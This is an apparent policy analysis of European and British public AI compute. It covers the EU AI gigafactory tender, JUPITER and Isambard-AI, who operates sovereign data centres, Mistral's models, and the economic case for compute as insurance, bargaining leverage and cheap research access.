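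The most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, has about as much computing power as 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In about five days, it could supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek needed to train V3. European governments therefore already own enough compute to train a good model of late 2024, though they would have to give one project the whole machine, which many users normally share, for a week.

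### Gigafactories

In January 2026 the member states passed Regulation 2026/150, which lets EuroHPC JU support much larger sites called AI gigafactories. On 30 July EuroHPC JU invited companies to bid for up to seven of them, in two sizes. The table combines the requirements in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) with the countries listed in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

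| | Medium (up to four) | Large (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money at opening, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
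| Main participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

The regulation let the EU either pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or promise to buy computing time. As Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains, the EU chose to buy computing time. Companies raise the money and build the site, and public authorities then pay for a share of its computing time over five years. If a group of companies never finishes its site, the public pays nothing. The EU's payments can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must contribute at least as much as the EU does. EuroHPC JU expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, most of it private money.

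The EU and national governments may spend €10 billion in total. But the EU has committed only €1 billion of its €5 billion share, and the rest depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have yet to agree. Including national money, commitments for the first phase total about €2 billion ($2.3 billion). At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 26,500 H100s for five years, slightly more than JUPITER's equivalent in H100s. The real number will probably be lower, because the money also covers software and support.

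The largest bid so far shows that public money may matter little to some projects. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn* describes a plan by AION, a group of French companies, for a 200-megawatt site with the computing power of 288,000 H100s. Crellin and Marchandon (2026), in *French consortium to bid for EU’s AI datacentre fund*, put the cost at €10 billion. France chose the medium size, so AION could get at most €500 million from the EU. If France and its partners only match that, public orders would cover 10% of the cost, and the orders promised for the first phase would cover 2%. Investors willing to risk the other 98% might well have built the site anyway, though a guaranteed customer can help them borrow more cheaply.

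### Seven sites against one

Crusoe, an American data centre company, designed its campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, to draw 1.2 gigawatts. Each of its eight buildings has room for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so the campus could hold the equivalent of about a million H100s. If all seven European gigafactories expand to the minimum size, the whole EU programme will still be smaller than this one American site, with 600,000 H100 equivalents and 930 megawatts. Companies may build more than the minimum, as AION plans to, but they would get no extra EU money.

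Timing makes the comparison worse. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the deadline moved to 3 December for large sites, and to 4 February 2027 for medium sites because some governments had not finished their budgets. The winners then have up to 18 months to open, so the first sites will probably open in the second half of 2028. If the trend Aschenbrenner extrapolated continues, the largest cluster that year will have 10 million H100 equivalents, 250 times as many as a large gigafactory must have when it opens.

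The EU's rules also encourage companies to spread their chips across several sites. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other firms plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. One site in each group must eventually have at least 75,000 H100 equivalents. But if only one site reaches that size, the EU divides its orders among the host countries in proportion to their chips. This gives more governments a reason to contribute, but also a reason to want some of the chips at home, and spreading the chips out makes large training runs harder.

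### Britain's public compute

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and smaller companies free time on public supercomputers. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. It has about a twentieth of the computing power that xAI installed in Memphis in 2024, but could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in three weeks if it did nothing else.

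In the same month the government published its Compute Roadmap, in which it promised to make the AI Research Resource 20 times larger by 2030. That would give Britain's researchers about 106,000 H100 equivalents, roughly what xAI had in 2024 and a tenth of what the Abilene campus can hold. The roadmap also calls for at least 6 gigawatts of data centres suited to AI by 2030, about five times the power of the Abilene campus. Private companies would build most of them, and the government would help mainly with planning permission and grid connections.

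In June 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a sovereign compute strategy to support British AI start-ups and £1.1 billion (about $1.5 billion) for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The chip funding is roughly 7% of what TSMC planned to spend on each of its first three Arizona fabs. It would go much further in chip design, where a leading-edge product can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But a British designer would still need TSMC or another foreign company to make its most advanced chips.

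The government had already made a smaller guarantee in November 2025, when it promised to buy up to £100 million of AI hardware from British start-ups if their products performed well enough. A promise like this costs the government little if the chips fail, but a start-up still has to find investors to pay for development.

### Who controls a data centre

A data centre in Frankfurt or London may have an American operator, American customers and American chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how common this is outside the United States. In 2024 the researchers used an AI search tool to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and searched by hand where it found nothing clear. They then checked the original news reports, government announcements and industry sources. Their list has 775 existing and planned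 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

For each project, they recorded who ran the data centre or provided its cloud services. They also weighted projects by investment, as a rough substitute for computing power.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
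| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, because more than a third of the investment has no known operator. The share in 2026 may differ further, since data collection ended before much of the current building boom. Searching for "sovereign" projects may also have missed ordinary commercial data centres, and Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources.

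There were similar numbers of private projects, public projects and public-private partnerships, but every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the United States has some legal claim over about 76% of the total. The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the companies store it abroad. The host country also has a claim, and its police can enter the data centre. Which government prevails depends on the company and on how forcefully each government presses its claim.

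A foreign data-centre operator can suspend a service overnight. If a foreign chip supplier refuses to sell more, the chips already installed will usually keep working for years. A government worried about a sudden cut-off should therefore care first about who runs its data centres.

The gigafactory rules deal fairly well with who operates the sites. An EU-controlled company must lead each project, staff in the EU must run the critical systems, and operational data must stay in the EU. But large customers, such as American cloud companies, may run their own share of a site without meeting all of these conditions. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable will probably include the American firms whose dominance Europe wants to reduce.

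The rules do much less about chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to ensure that bidders can get them, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Operators who buy American chips must also comply with any American restrictions on their use, according to EuroHPC JU's preliminary slides from June. The tender calls for protection from foreign laws, but the EU can't fully provide that protection while it depends on American hardware.

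### What Mistral can do with less compute

Mistral, in Paris, is Europe's best-known developer of large models. In December 2025 it released Large 3, trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Mistral had released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that anyone can download.

A trillion-parameter model doesn't necessarily need a frontier compute budget. Suppose that, like DeepSeek's V3, it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, say 50 billion, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which 3,000 chips could complete in about ten weeks at the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3. Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly matched Grok 4, used even less compute.

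A European lab can train a useful model on a few thousand chips, but it would need many more to test new ideas and serve millions of customers. A larger public supercomputer would help most with testing, because a lab can run many small trials on whatever chips are free.

The downloaded model is also valuable in itself. At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s. A hospital with a copy can keep using it whatever happens in Washington or Beijing, or at Mistral.

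But Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers, so it does not prove that Europe is independent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which describes this reliance, also notes that strong Chinese models can be downloaded very cheaply, which weakens the commercial case for building another general model in Europe. A government that funds one is mainly paying for trusted developers who can check the model, repair it and adapt it to sensitive work.

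### Winning and insurance

A government might subsidise compute to win the race, to protect itself against being cut off, to bargain better with foreign suppliers, or to give its own researchers and firms cheap access. The sceptic's 2022 objection, that the rivals are far larger, is stronger against some of these aims than others.

The spending gap is a decisive reason not to try to win the race. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. The EU's gigafactory programme aims for €30 billion of public and private money over several years, about 5% of what those companies are expected to invest in that one year. Economic models of unequal contests suggest that a side this far behind should spend little or nothing on competing for first place. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) believes that most states are pursuing the wrong goal.

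In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, published by Cambridge's Bennett School, Liu (2026) calls complete self-reliance in AI "an illusion and unachievable". Liu instead recommends small coalitions of countries with complementary strengths. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each supply a different part of the technology for connecting AI chips with light.

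Insurance is different, because the amount a country needs depends on its own hospitals, offices and power grid. In June 2026 the American government showed that the risk is real by ordering Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brookings reports that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

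Suppose a country wants to keep AI running for a million essential workers, each using a million tokens a day, on a downloaded model that uses 50 billion parameters per token. This takes 10^23 operations a day. About 3,500 H100s could do it at the rate DeepSeek achieved in training, or 10,500 at a third of that rate. Britain could meet the higher figure with two machines like Isambard-AI, and those chips would be just as useful even if the United States had ten times as many.

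Suppose the country's annual output is €4 trillion, and each year there is a 2% chance of a cut-off that would cost it 1% of output. The expected loss is €800 million a year, so a reserve that prevented half the damage would be worth up to €400 million a year. The 10,500 chips would cost about $315 million and last perhaps five years, or about $63 million a year, which leaves plenty for electricity, buildings and staff. If the risk were much lower, the reserve might not be worth having.

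The gigafactories provide only part of this insurance. Under the tender, operators need only make their best efforts to clear space for a very large public job, such as training a major model. A government that wants a reserve should negotiate a firm right to take over capacity in an emergency and test in advance whether its hospitals can switch to another model.

### Bargaining power and cheap access

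Having an alternative can save money even if nobody uses it. Suppose a foreign AI service is worth €100 million a year to a health system. Without an alternative, the supplier can charge almost that much. If the health system could instead run a downloaded model on public chips for €20 million and get €70 million of benefit from it, it would be €50 million better off. It would then refuse to pay the foreign supplier more than €50 million, because above that price the downloaded model would be the better deal.

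If the downloaded model fell so far behind that it was worth only €30 million, the supplier could charge €90 million. The objection about size therefore weakens the argument from bargaining power but doesn't defeat it. Europe needs access to a model that is good enough, even if it isn't the best.

Europe's strongest bargaining position comes from ASML's lithography machines, but using that position as a threat could destroy it. Liu gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Brookings also advises against threats and thinks mutual dependence already gives both sides a reason for restraint.

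Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four options. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with the United States or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. None of these options requires winning the race. ASML is an example of specialising, and the joint purchase of gigafactory time is a modest form of sharing sovereignty.

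Aligning with Washington may conflict with the other strategies. The EU joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition in June 2026. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would forbid members to join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Officials may never send it, but if they did, it could discourage the EU from building shared computing capacity with Japan and South Korea. A country that also wants to hedge should at least make sure it can move its data and software to another supplier.

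The objection about size does not weaken the case for cheap access, because a biologist in Leeds gains from an hour on a supercomputer however many chips Microsoft has. If 500 research groups shared Isambard-AI equally, each would have about 11 chips all year, worth $190,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Few university groups could afford that. It is harder to tell whether their research is worth the cost, and whether companies given public computing time would have paid for it anyway.

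Public buyers also risk overpaying. The gigafactory rules cap the price of a unit of computing after expansion at the price agreed at the start. If market prices fall by 30% a year, the same computing will cost only about a third as much after three years, and a government still paying the original price would be subsidising the operator more than its researchers.

Money for compute also has to compete with money for data and models. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, two researchers at the consulting firm Accenture, offer a formula for a country's control over its AI models:

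M = 1 − e^(−a × x) + θ × D × C

M has a maximum of 1. x is spending on models, a is how productive that spending is, D and C are the country's capacities in data and compute on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ measures how much data and compute strengthen each other. Spending on D and C also has diminishing returns. Suppose each billion euros closes half of the remaining gap to 1. A country that spends €2.32 billion on compute and €0.32 billion on data reaches 0.8 in compute and 0.2 in data, and their product is 0.16. If it splits the same money equally, both reach 0.6 and the product is 0.36. Singh and Sengupta have no measured values for θ or the other parameters, so the formula can't be used to set a budget, but it shows how a country could buy too many chips for the data it has.

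### The case for spending more

Brookings argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and their partners should spend several hundred billion dollars over several years, mainly on AI for industry and physical machines. Its main concern is that dependence on foreign systems will become harder to undo. Once a foreign system runs a factory or a railway, its supplier accumulates the data, workers learn its tools, and replacing it interrupts a service people need. A government that waits until the danger is obvious may find the alternative too expensive.

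Suppose AI services grow to 5% of the EU's output, or about €900 billion a year, and Europe buys them all from abroad. If European competition lowered their prices by a tenth, customers would save €90 billion a year, which could repay even a very large investment within a few years. But American labs already compete with one another and with cheap Chinese models, so prices might fall anyway. Europe would also need a product good enough for customers to switch to.

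Brookings accepts that China is too strong in ordinary robots to beat on price, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. It recommends concentrating on hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where buyers may refuse a Chinese system at any price. This is more promising than building another general model, because local engineers and data would give European firms an advantage there. These firms would still need foreign chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings suggests as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

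Public purchasing may be a better source of money than new subsidies. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 1% of that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money planned for the whole gigafactory programme. If the €20 billion were spent on European AI services that cost 20% more than equally good foreign ones, about €3.3 billion of it would be a subsidy. Governments could pay for these services from existing budgets, without the unanimous agreement that a larger EU budget requires.

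They would have to place real orders, though. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had committed customers and a single company responsible for delivery, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Like Airbus, the gigafactories have some guaranteed sales and a company responsible for each site. But most of those sales depend on a budget that the EU has not yet passed, so a company can't borrow much against them.
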